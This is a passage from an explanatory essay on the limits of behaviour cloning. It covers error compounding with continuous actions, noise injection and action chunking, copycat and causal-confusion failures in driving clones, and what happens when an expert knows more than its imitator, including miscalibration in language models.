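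These conditions favour cloning, since the expert was consistent and had no information that the clone lacked. The results confirm that a long horizon isn't necessarily harmful in itself, but they don't measure how often a human expert would meet these conditions.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

All the bounds for discrete actions rely on the clone matching the expert exactly most of the time. This is unrealistic for a steering angle, because a clone that turns the wheel by 2.001 degrees when the driver turns it by 2 has not matched exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives a simple case in which the average size of a learner's error falls as 1/n, while the chance that it matches the expert exactly stays at zero. Then p is 1, so the bounds in terms of p guarantee nothing. Rounding the angles to whole degrees would make exact matches possible,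 but it would introduce rounding errors that can grow.

How fast the loss grows depends on the size of the errors and on how the system responds to them. The paper proves that a clone can do exponentially worse when it acts than it does on the expert's states, even when the system is *stable*, which means that the effect of a small push shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that the system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it, and that the expert is consistent and smooth, so that a small change in the state produces only a small change in the action. In the worst case, the loss over a horizon of T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the expert's states, until it reaches a cap. That factor is about 130 at a horizon of 100 and about 17,000 at 200.

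The proof uses two systems that nobody could tell apart from the demonstrations. The state consists of two numbers, a drift d and a wobble w, and the action consists of two numbers, a₁ and a₂, which are added to them. With one choice of the paper's constants, the next values d′ and w′ are

$$\text{System A:}\quad d' = 1.4d + 0.6w + a_1, \qquad w' = -0.6d + 0.2w + a_2$$

$$\text{System B:}\quad d' = -0.9d + 0.6w + a_1, \qquad w' = 0.2w + a_2$$

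Both systems settle down when no control is applied. In A, the drift would grow if it acted alone, but it also pushes the wobble in the opposite direction, and the wobble then pulls the drift back.

In both systems, the expert responds to a wobble w with a₁ = −0.6w and a₂ = 0, which keeps the drift at zero and shrinks the wobble to a fifth of its size at each step. The recordings from A and B are therefore identical. The experts differ only in how they would correct a drift d, which never occurs in the demonstrations. The expert in A would add −1.4d to a₁, and the expert in B would add +0.9d.

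The clone copies a₁ = −0.6w, because the data clearly show it, and has to choose some correction kd for the drift. The 0.6w in each system then cancels, and what remains is

$$d' = (1.4 + k)\,d \quad\text{in A}, \qquad\qquad d' = (k - 0.9)\,d \quad\text{in B}$$

The drift shrinks in A only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes the drift grow by 15% per step in either system, or about a thousandfold in fifty steps. By copying the expert faithfully where it had data, the clone has also cancelled the pull that would have kept A stable.

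The full proof adds a second group of demonstrations, in which the expert's first action is a complicated function of the starting position. The clone can't learn this function perfectly, and its small error creates the initial drift. A clone could keep the drift from growing exponentially by not responding to wobbles, but then it would no longer be imitating the expert, which would directly add to its error.

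This result holds however the learner uses the data. It covers inverse reinforcement learning too, unless the learner can also try things out in the environment. However, it applies only to policies that are smooth, choose actions from the current state alone, and have the same amount of randomness everywhere. A policy that alternated between two opposite corrections could avoid exponential growth in simple cases, because one of the two would be right. If the system is unstable when left alone, the paper proves exponential growth for every kind of policy, provided that the state has enough dimensions.

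When the researchers trained clones on a system of this type, the held-out loss fell during training while the error in use rose. Random actions beat every learned policy over a long enough run, because the system was stable and random actions did not destabilise it. Still, the theorem describes a worst case. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and the clones there worked over horizons of 500.

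In practice, the most important way to avoid exponential growth is better data. If the expert's states are spread out enough, the loss grows only linearly with the horizon, even for plain cloning of a smooth expert. In the example, a few demonstrations containing some drift would be enough to tell the two experts apart, since one responds with −1.4d and the other with +0.9d. As in the Goldilocks regime, the expert must have at least occasionally visited the states the clone will reach.

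### Adding noise to the demonstrations

A good driver seldom drifts, so the drift has to be introduced deliberately. One way is to add noise to the expert's steering. If the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees, the computer might add a random 0.7, so the car receives 2.7 and the driver has to correct the result. The log records the driver's own steering, without the noise. Pomerleau calculated ALVINN's corrections from the geometry of the road, but here the expert supplies them, so the method also works where nobody knows the right correction in advance.

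*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that adding noise during data collection prevents exponential growth if the expert can keep the system stable and both the expert and the system are smooth. The trajectory error is then at most proportional to T times the clone's error on the recorded data. The noise doesn't need special design, because the system magnifies it in the same directions as the clone's mistakes, so the data contains the most examples of the most dangerous deviations.

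If the log contains the noisy action instead of the intended one, the clone learns the noise. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the researchers added noise of about 0.4 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1. Clones trained on the noisy actions failed badly, while clones trained on the intended ones did better than clones of undisturbed demonstrations. Leaving some demonstrations undisturbed also helps, because noise moves the expert off the path that the clone should normally follow. The theorem assumes an even mix, but in the experiment the proportion made little difference once there were enough noisy runs.

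In HalfCheetah, enough noise worked about as well as DAgger, which queries the expert, and DART, which shapes the noise to resemble the learner's errors. Both methods need several rounds of training and data collection, while plain noise needs only one. In a simulated humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than either. But the experts in these tests were trained networks, and a human expert such as a surgeon would object to having their movements disturbed. The paper also warns that uniform noise may be unsuitable for tasks that need great dexterity.

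### Committing to several actions

Robotics engineers often use a different remedy, *action chunking*. The clone observes the state, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing the state again. This appears risky because the robot acts without new observations in the meantime.

In a stable system, though, the blindness can be useful. The damage in systems A and B came from feedback, because the clone corrected its own drift wrongly. While it carries out a fixed sequence, it doesn't respond to the drift, and the system's stability makes the drift fade. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that with long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, whatever the horizon. The proof also assumes that the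 clone's policy would be stable in the system it has implicitly learned, even if that differs from the real one.

On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting longer sequences without executing them helped much less. Chunking suits robot arms because a low-level controller usually holds the arm at the position the policy outputs, which makes the system stable. In HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

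This explanation may be correct without being the main reason chunking works in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes another. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, while people act on what they remember. Suppose a person pauses for a second before closing the gripper. A clone given two nearly identical frames can't distinguish the start of the pause from its end, so it may predict more waiting each time. If it commits to a sequence of actions that includes the end of the pause, the gripper closes.

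To test this, they compared clones of experts who used only the current state with clones of experts who also used the past. They used four simulated tasks, including screwing on a table leg and inserting a gear, with at least 200 demonstrations for each. The clones always predicted fifteen actions, then carried out a chunk of between one and fifteen of them before observing again. When the expert used only the current state, the clone usually did best with chunks of one action. Longer chunks helped when the expert relied on memory. On the table-leg task, the researchers tried to reduce compounding errors directly with a variant of DAgger, and this changed the best chunk length much less than changing the expert did. When they gave the clones a long enough history, chunking no longer helped, and the policies that observed most often performed best.

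This is fairly strong evidence that memory matters more on tasks like these, though the direct comparison with compounding errors comes from a single task. The evidence also conflicts with the tool-hanging result, where the expert used only the current state and chunking still helped. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the clone in that experiment had too little data, which would have made compounding errors worse than usual. They also suggest that, because the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, keeping only its successes could have made the remaining demonstrations look as if they depended on the past.

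Their finding means that, when a learner copies people, chunking partly hides a different problem. They describe human experts as "inevitably non-Markovian", meaning that what a person does depends on more than the current state as the learner sees it. The realizability condition then fails for any clone with a short memory, however large its network.

### Changing only the optimiser

The *optimiser*, the procedure that turns the training loss into parameter changes, can also affect how a clone behaves outside the demonstrations. In *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed only the optimiser and kept the data, loss and network the same. The trained models performed better in use on control, robotics and language tasks, often without a corresponding improvement in held-out loss.

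Their explanation resembles the example with drift and wobble. Standard optimisers best learn the features that vary most in the training data. A feature that hardly varies contributes little to the loss, so the network may represent it poorly. Once the clone acts, its own errors can make that feature vary a lot. Their method measures how the inputs to each layer vary and rescales the updates so that the network also learns the features that vary less. They also construct two simple policies, where the one with much lower held-out loss has much higher error on the states it reaches itself.

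No optimiser could learn the right drift correction from demonstrations that contain no drift. A better optimiser can only make fuller use of what little drift the demonstrations do contain.

### Text and public decisions

When a language model copies human writing, several of the conditions for mild growth hold. Tokens are discrete, a single network handles every position, and training uses the logarithmic loss. The next state is simply the text so far plus the new token. Reward is also sparse if a reader gives each answer one overall score. The exponential result for continuous actions therefore doesn't apply directly, and a long answer won't necessarily fail just because it contains thousands of decisions.

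Realizability is the most doubtful premise. A doctor who writes to a patient has examined the patient and remembers earlier cases, but little of this appears in the text that the model sees, so no function of that text alone could reproduce what the doctor would write. The expert's choices also vary, and Foster and colleagues show that this makes imitation harder when the variation affects the outcome. Choosing between two synonyms adds almost nothing to σ², but choosing whether to tell the patient about a bad prognosis may add a lot. The policy may also have to become more complicated as texts get longer, as it did in Foster and colleagues' small test of text generation. The simple rule for the next state is also incomplete once a person replies or a computer runs the model's code.

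The demonstrations cover some of the states the model will reach, because people sometimes write down a mistake and then correct it. But published text has usually been edited, which removes these corrections, much as a skilled driver's log contains few examples of steering back on course. Copying text probably falls somewhere between the Goldilocks and hard regimes, depending on how far the model strays from what people write.

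Copying decisions about public policy looks much more like the hard regime. The horizon is short, since a central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year makes only eighty decisions in a decade. But there are few demonstrations, the economy's response is uncertain, and the officials act on history and private conversations that no dataset contains. A clone could easily create a situation that none of them faced. The remedies from robotics don't transfer well. Chunking would mean fixing several rate decisions in advance and relying on the economy to stabilise without further intervention. And no central bank would let researchers add random amounts to its interest rate to record how the officials correct it.

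## Learning cues that merely accompany the human's decisions

The error rate ε measures how often a clone's actions differ from the expert's in states the expert visits. It doesn't show which features the clone uses to predict those actions, and a clone can predict them very well from the wrong features.

Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then pulls away. At ten decisions a second, the log holds 300 decisions to brake, followed by a long run of decisions to accelerate. A policy that repeats the previous action gets all of these right except the first decision to accelerate. But if this policy controlled the car, it would never leave the light, because its own previous action would always be to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to introduce the *copycat problem*.

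A learner can copy the previous action only if its inputs reveal that action. Some designs supply it directly, but a learner can also infer it from the car's speed, or from successive camera frames, which engineers provide to show that speed. The previous action predicts the next one well because drivers seldom change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. In the simulated driving data used in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the controls barely moved in 69% of steps and moved a lot in only 9%.

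### Why training can favour the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a similar example. A camera films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but a clone can learn to use it as the signal to brake.

For example, suppose a log of 120,000 frames includes 100 ten-second stops for pedestrians, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame.

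| Pedestrian ahead | Brake light | Driver's action | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | Drives on | 109,900 |
| Yes | Off | Brakes | 100 |
| Yes | On | Brakes | 9,900 |
| No | On | Drives on | 100 |

The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in 200 frames, or one in 600. The rule "brake when there is a pedestrian ahead" is never wrong, but pedestrians are much harder to detect in a camera image than the light is. If the clone misjudged whether a pedestrian was ahead in 1% of frames, it would make 1,200 errors. Training would therefore favour the light rule, which would also score better on held-out frames from the same driver.

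When this clone drives, the light is off at first, so the clone doesn't brake. The light therefore stays off, and the clone never stops for anyone. Covering the dashboard would raise the clone's loss but make it a much safer driver.

### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information can do this kind of harm. Their five simulated tasks were getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing three Atari games. For each task, they trained two clones with the same architecture on the same demonstrations from experts trained by reinforcement learning. In MountainCar and Hopper, one clone received the expert's previous action as an extra input, while the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, one clone received the game screen with a symbol for the previous action printed on it,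 while the other received the ordinary screen.

Both clones had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clone that wasn't given the previous action approached the expert's score. The clone that was given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the clone given the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the other clone but also a lower score.

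The researchers added the harmful cue to these tasks, but ordinary driving data can already contain one. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dequan Wang and colleagues trained clones to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Clones that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than clones that did not. But the clones with past positions drove worse. They needed an average of 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3 and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

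### Cars that stop and never restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained clones in CARLA, a driving simulator, to imitate a scripted program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The clones received a camera image, their current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Speed was the misleading cue. A car that was stationary in one frame of the data was nearly always stationary in the next, so the clones learned to associate low speed with no throttle. Some stopped at a traffic light or behind another car and never moved again.

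Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*. Removing the speed reading may not solve it, since *Addressing Limitations of State Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* points out that it can arise from any indication that the clone has stopped, including information the clone has to infer.

More data sometimes made the problem worse. On the empty streets of a new town in new weather, when clones were trained on 100 hours of driving instead of 10, the share of runs that timed out rose from 4% to 42%, and the share completed fell from 91% to 55%. In the familiar town and weather, both sets of clones completed at least 96% of runs, so a test there would not have revealed the difference. Codevilla and colleagues also found that more data led to more runs in which the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Their explanation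 is that most of the extra hours repeat common behaviour, so the variety of the data grows too slowly. In the new town with familiar weather, however, time-outs on empty streets fell from 13% to 8%.

A partial remedy was to make the network predict the car's speed from the camera image as well as choose an action. This encouraged it to learn visual signs of how fast a car should be going, such as open road or the colour of a traffic light. In the new town and weather, the change raised the completion rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

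The data also left much of the network's behaviour undetermined. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds drove differently in dense traffic. One often hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop even when nothing was in its way.

### Hiding the previous action

If clones are copying their earlier actions, their actions should be easier to predict from those earlier actions than the expert's are. Wen and colleagues tested this in six simulated robot tasks. They gave the clones the current and previous positions of the robot's joints, but not their velocities, then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. The network's error was lower for the clones than for the experts in all six tasks. In Walker2d, a walking task, the squared error was about a fifth as large. Clones whose actions were more predictable, relative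 to the expert's, tended to earn less reward. In HalfCheetah, a running task, some clones never started to move.

Discarding the history would prevent copying but also lose useful information. In five of the six tasks, clones that saw two observations outperformed clones that saw only one. Wen and colleagues therefore tried to remove only the harmful information. One network turns the observations into features, from which the clone chooses its action. A second network, the *adversary*, is trained to predict the previous action from those features, while the first is trained to make that prediction difficult. The adversary also receives the current action. Otherwise, the first network would have to remove all information about the previous action, including whatever helps predict the current one.

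This method raised the average reward in Walker2d from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. In Hopper, a version that used only the adversary predicted the expert's next action with about ten times the squared error of the plain clone, but earned more than twice the reward. An engineer choosing between the two by held-out loss would therefore have picked the one that earned less reward.

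The method did not work well with camera images. In a CARLA test with dense traffic, Chuang and colleagues found that it completed 31 of 100 runs, while plain cloning from the same history completed 34. Their own method completed 52, and DAgger completed 43 even with the help of 150,000 expert labels. Their method uses one network to predict only the change in action since the last step, so knowing the previous action is much less useful. A second network chooses the action from the current frame and the first network's features. Training the second network doesn't alter the first, so the shortcut can't return that way.

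To check that the improvement came from less copying, Chuang and colleagues replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which made the car appear to have been standing still. They did this only when the car was moving and the clone had chosen to keep going. Plain clones then stopped in 41% of cases, and the improved ones in 16%. Since the current view of the road had not changed, this is good evidence that their method reduces copying, but it also shows that some remains.

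### The same past with a different destination

In recorded drives, the car usually keeps going in the same direction, so a planner can score well by extrapolating its recent motion. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a test in which extrapolation isn't enough. They took 3,888 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, kept the first second of each, and added new destinations that required turning, changing lanes or going straight, which produced 9,096 scenes. The planner had to drive to the destination in a simulator, where its actions affected what happened next.

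An imitation planner reached 51% of the original destinations, but only 21% of those in the larger set. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the planner chose its most probable path without regard to the destination. When the researchers picked the one of its six predicted paths that ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 31% of the larger set. The test is also less direct evidence of copying than the frozen frames, since a planner might fail to turn left because it had seen too few left turns.

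Adding reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 31% to 50%, and cars almost never got stuck. But the share of scenes with a collision rose from 16% to 22%, and the share in which a car left the road rose from 9% to 27%. Rewarding progress towards a destination gets a car moving again but doesn't ensure it drives safely.

### Is it a causal error?

De Haan and colleagues regard these failures as causal errors. An input is a *cause* of the expert's action if changing only that input would change what the expert does. We could test the brake light by switching it on ourselves and watching the driver. If the driver ignores the light, it isn't a cause, however well it predicts braking. Deliberately changing an input in this way is called an *intervention*.

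Standard statistical methods could not identify the causes in MountainCar from the demonstrations alone. These methods check whether an input helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. But in MountainCar, the previous state and action determine the current state, so even the true causes appear not to help with the prediction.

De Haan and colleagues therefore used *targeted intervention*, which has three steps:

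1. They train one network to act on any subset of the inputs. During training, they switch inputs off at random and tell the network which ones are off. With n inputs, this gives 2ⁿ possible policies.
2. They let the network act with different subsets and record the total reward of each run. A simple linear model then estimates how much each input helps. Alternatively, they find states where the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there.
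3. They keep the subset that performs best, or the one that best predicts the expert's answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, this method identified the true causes. After tens of trial runs, the clone performed nearly as well as it would have without the planted cue. When the method used questions to the expert, it also did better than DAgger, which needed hundreds of questions in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

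The method works best when each input is either a cause or a nuisance. When the researchers deliberately mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the score when the method could ask the expert questions fell from −140 to −165. For the Atari games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat, and asking the expert did not help. They tested the method only on cues they had added themselves.

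Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis. A common cause of two things can mislead a learner that can't see it, but they found that every relevant variable in de Haan and colleagues' benchmarks was visible. In that case,

$$P(a \mid \mathrm{do}(s)) = P(a \mid s)$$

The left side is the probability that the expert takes action a if somebody puts them in state s, and the right side is the probability when they reach s in the ordinary way. If the two are equal, a clone can learn the right rule from observation alone, given unlimited data covering every state and a model that can represent the expert. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the clone's errors to limited data or an unsuitable model. The errors occur mostly in a few rare states, and feedback from the clone's own actions then makes those states common.

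In the pedestrian example, the 100 frames with a pedestrian and the light off are enough to refute the light rule, but they contribute too little to the loss for training to correct it.

If Spencer and colleagues are right, better training should make the previous action harmless without any intervention, whereas if the problem is causal, the clone should keep misusing it until somebody finds out whether the expert responds to it. When Spencer and colleagues trained clones on 25 demonstrations in MountainCar, clones that saw the previous action scored −105 and clones that didn't scored −108, both close to the expert's −100. Adding the previous action lowered the average reward by 13% in Ant and 17% in Walker2d, two robot tasks, but results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. De Haan and colleagues' experiments also partly support the data explanation, since some of their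 clones caught up when they had enough demonstrations, though the stopped cars show that the extra data has to be of the right kind.

The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. De Haan and colleagues would find the nuisance input and remove it, which requires trial runs or an expert. Spencer and colleagues would keep it, because knowing a driver's previous action can help the clone drive smoothly, for example. They would run the clone in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then give more weight to demonstrations of those states.

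In the pedestrian example, a clone that follows the light never brakes, so the light stays off throughout each ten-second encounter instead of for one frame. The 100 frames with a pedestrian and the light off would then count a hundred times as much, adding the equivalent of 10,000 errors to the light rule's total. The pedestrian rule would still have about 1,200 errors if they were spread evenly, so retraining would favour it. The retrained clone would reach different states, so the procedure would have to be repeated.

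Spencer and colleagues prove that this kind of reweighting can keep the loss linear in the horizon. If γ is the error in the estimated weights and ε is now the error on the reweighted demonstrations, the extra loss is at most uT(ε + γ). They did not show that reweighting improves on cloning in practice, because their benchmarks were too easy to leave much room for improvement.

Spencer and colleagues better explain the benchmarks where every variable is visible, but reweighting only works if the log contains cases where the cue appears without the cause, or the cause without the cue. If no frame showed a pedestrian while the light was off, there would be nothing to reweight, and somebody would have to create that situation. Both sides agree that a hidden common cause could mislead a clone even with unlimited data.

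### Matching decisions without the reason

A clone of human judgement can make the same mistake. For example, a housing officer might decide whether to evict tenants who are behind on their rent, and let them stay if they fell behind because of illness. Whenever a tenant mentions being ill, the officer asks for a doctor's letter and adds it to the file. In the records, everyone who stayed has a letter and nobody who was evicted has one. A clone could learn to let tenants stay if there is a letter in the file, and it would match every decision the officer made.

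Once the clone takes over, nobody asks tenants for letters. Those who are ill but don't think to send one lose their homes, while a tenant who fell behind for another reason can stay by attaching a letter about an old injury. Training the clone on more of the officer's files would not correct this, because illness and letters always go together in them. Somebody would have to show the officer the file of a sick tenant with no letter and ask for a decision.

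Anyone who already suspects the letter can easily ask that question, but the clone might be using any of the many other details in a file. The mistake would also be harder to notice than a car that stays stopped at a green light, because a wrongful eviction looks much like any other eviction in the records.

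## When the human knows or can do more than the imitator

The housing officer's clone relied on doctors' letters, but the right extra files could have corrected it, because each file also showed whether the tenant was ill. If the officer instead phones every tenant before deciding and keeps no notes, the reason for each decision is missing from every file, and adding more files won't help. A clone may also see everything the expert saw and still lack the skill to do what the expert did. Both problems would remain even with unlimited demonstrations and a learning algorithm that fitted them perfectly.

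### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem of hidden knowledge with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A clone trains on many such rounds, but its data include only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

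Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the expert opens. The expert opens each box in half the rounds, so the clone learns that P(a = 1) = ½. Nobody could make a better prediction without knowing θ. But when the clone acts on this prediction, it opens a box at random and finds the prize only half the time.

The clone also becomes wrongly certain of success. Suppose it has chosen box 1 and uses the same model to predict what is inside. By Bayes' rule,

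$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1)=\frac{P(a=1\mid\theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{P(a=1)}=\frac{1\times\frac12}{\frac12}=1$$

The clone therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and would have done the same if it had chosen box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The prediction is correct for the expert, who never opened a box with a frog in it, but the clone's true probability of finding a prize is still ½.

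The calculation treats the choice of box as a clue. This makes sense for somebody watching the expert, because the expert would not have opened box 1 unless the prize was there. Updating a belief in this way is called *conditioning*. But the clone chose its box by the equivalent of a coin toss, which reveals nothing about where the prize is. The clone should treat its own choice as an intervention, like switching on the brake light to see whether the driver responds. An intervention can change what happens afterwards, but it is not evidence about what came before:

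$$P(\theta=1\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=P(\theta=1)=\tfrac12$$

$$P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

When there is only one box, opening it ends the false certainty. False certainty does more damage over a sequence of decisions. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others each pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The clone doesn't know which is best, so it starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best.

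Suppose the clone plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, its belief that machine 3 is the best still rises from 20% to 33%. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the belief falls to 8%.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays with each method. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine, and in one the clone played the same bad machine 19 times. With intervention, the clone tried more machines early, and 14 of the last 15 plays across the three runs were on the best one. Three runs are only an illustration, but the paper cites proofs that intervention converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

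A language model can make the same mistake with its own text. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that guesses "Maxwell" when it has to say who wrote a research paper. People who name an author have usually seen the paper, so in human writing the name is good evidence of who wrote it. The model then treats its own guess as equally good evidence and writes the rest of its answer as if Maxwell were the author.

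The housing officer's clone could do this too. The officer learned on the phone which tenants would soon be able to pay, so the tenants the officer let stay usually caught up with their rent. The clone has to choose effectively at random among tenants whose files look alike. It would still predict that the ones it lets stay will catch up, and might conclude that they don't need a repayment plan.

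### When the delusion disappears

If the clone can observe where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, because its choice adds no information about the prize's location. The delusion also has little effect when the clone's observations soon reveal the hidden fact. For example, a language model with the title page in its prompt doesn't have to infer who the author is. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical tasks to be like this. The danger is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more.

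More demonstrations don't help, because the expert always opens the box that contains the prize. A larger model would only learn this pattern more exactly. The data include no rounds in which somebody opens a box without knowing what is in it.

Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the learner act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done. The learner adjusts its predictions towards the expert's choice, but the round continues from the learner's own choice. It therefore learns that its own actions reveal nothing about the hidden fact. The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas this procedure needs the expert's answers however good the learner is. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem unsolved when only recorded demonstrations are available.

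Douglas and colleagues show that real outcomes can correct the delusion without an expert. In their test, a model had to open a lock by setting 15 switches to match a secret code. The first ten digits were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so their locks always opened. The model learned the first ten digits and guessed the last five, but still predicted that the lock would open.

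The researchers then retrained the model on its own games, labelling the unsuccessful ones as failures. A measure of the gap between the predicted and true chances of opening the lock fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had learned that it might be wrong, but its accuracy at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it had no way of learning the random digits. The improvement required the labels. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on its own text, with nothing to check it against, would only confirm its delusions.

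### What an informed expert never demonstrates

Someone who doesn't know which of several boxes holds a prize might shake them first. An expert who knows has no reason to, so the clone never sees it done. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly the clone can do as a result, using an example with four doors. The first door opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other three gives a reward of 2, and the remaining two give −2 each. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The clone doesn't know, so it learns to open one of those three doors at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. It would do better to work out the code for the first door, but the expert never demonstrates this.

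Weihs and colleagues prove a general rule. Let s be what the expert sees and o the part of it that the clone sees. If the clone can represent any policy based on o, perfect training gives

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\mid o\right]$$

The clone's policy is the average of the expert's policy over all the situations that look the same to the clone. This average can be a bad policy even if the expert always acts perfectly. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, ten steps away, and can see only one step ahead. An expert who knows where the goal is walks straight there in ten steps. A sensible robot would walk one way until it saw the end of the corridor and turn back if necessary, which takes 19 steps on average. But if the clone trains on the expert's choices at positions all along the corridor, it learns to go left or right with equal probability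 at each step until it sees an end, and takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

In a two-dimensional version of this task, clones did almost as well as possible when the expert could see no further than they could, but much worse when the expert could see even slightly further.

*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar problem in hospital scheduling. One expert knows which patients will arrive later and almost never has to turn away a top-priority patient. A clone can copy the expert's decisions about today's patients, but it doesn't know how many places to keep free for later arrivals. The paper concludes that this difference in knowledge lowers performance however well the clone learns.

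One remedy is to copy the expert only where copying is possible. Weihs and colleagues train a second imitator to predict the expert's actions from what the learner can see. The learner imitates the expert where these predictions are accurate and learns from reward elsewhere. In the test with the doors, this method scored 1, the best possible score without knowing which door gives a reward of 2, while the best pure imitation method scored −0.59. However, the method needs a reward function. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) instead changes the expert, keeping its actions close to those it would take without the extra information. According to the paper, a better-informed expert performs better but is harder to copy.

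### Asking as often as the human did

The same averaging affects how often a clone asks for information. In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, the AI researcher Leo Gao argues that a clone asks as often as the human did, even if it needs to ask more often.

Suppose a doctor examines patients with headaches and sends 5% of them for a scan. A clone sees only the typed notes, and somebody with only the notes might need to scan 30% to be equally safe. The clone will still scan about 5%, because the doctor did. For the other 95%, it has to report findings from an examination it didn't do, such as no swelling behind the eyes.

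Gao points out that choosing an action from the averaged policy is equivalent to guessing the missing information and then acting as though the guess were an observation. The clone acts confidently because it copies a doctor who had that information, and its output gives no sign that anything is missing. Designers can try to give it everything the doctor knew, but it will guess anything they forget.

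A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. The clone may be perfectly calibrated about what the doctor would write, but patients care about whether the swelling is there, and the training loss doesn't reward calibration about that. Gao therefore expects the problem to persist even in superhuman models. Reinforcement learning could reduce it, because overconfidence lowers the reward, but somebody has to specify that reward or train a model of it.

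The reverse can happen if the clone knows more than the expert. If the doctor always looks up drug interactions that the clone already knows, the clone will look them up too and ignore the result. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it wastes resources and can make a system seem less capable than it is.

An AI that learns by copying careful people sees less checking the more those people already know. For example, a senior doctor who recognises a rare disease at a glance doesn't show the AI how to find out whether a patient has it.

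### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can test Gao's argument. If the example responses contain facts the model doesn't know, training should teach it to state facts without knowing them. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, and 3,468 prompts with responses written by volunteers.

They used another model to split each response into claims and write five questions about each claim that required knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions received a supporting answer and no more than two received a contradicting one. About 21% of the claims that required knowledge failed this test. The researchers removed these claims and had the responses rewritten. 302 responses became refusals because too little was left.

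They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. In a controlled comparison, they also trained every model on the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the share of known claims.

| Training responses | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
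| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Unknown claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |
| Controlled: 100% known | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| Controlled: 50% known | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| Controlled: 0% known | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

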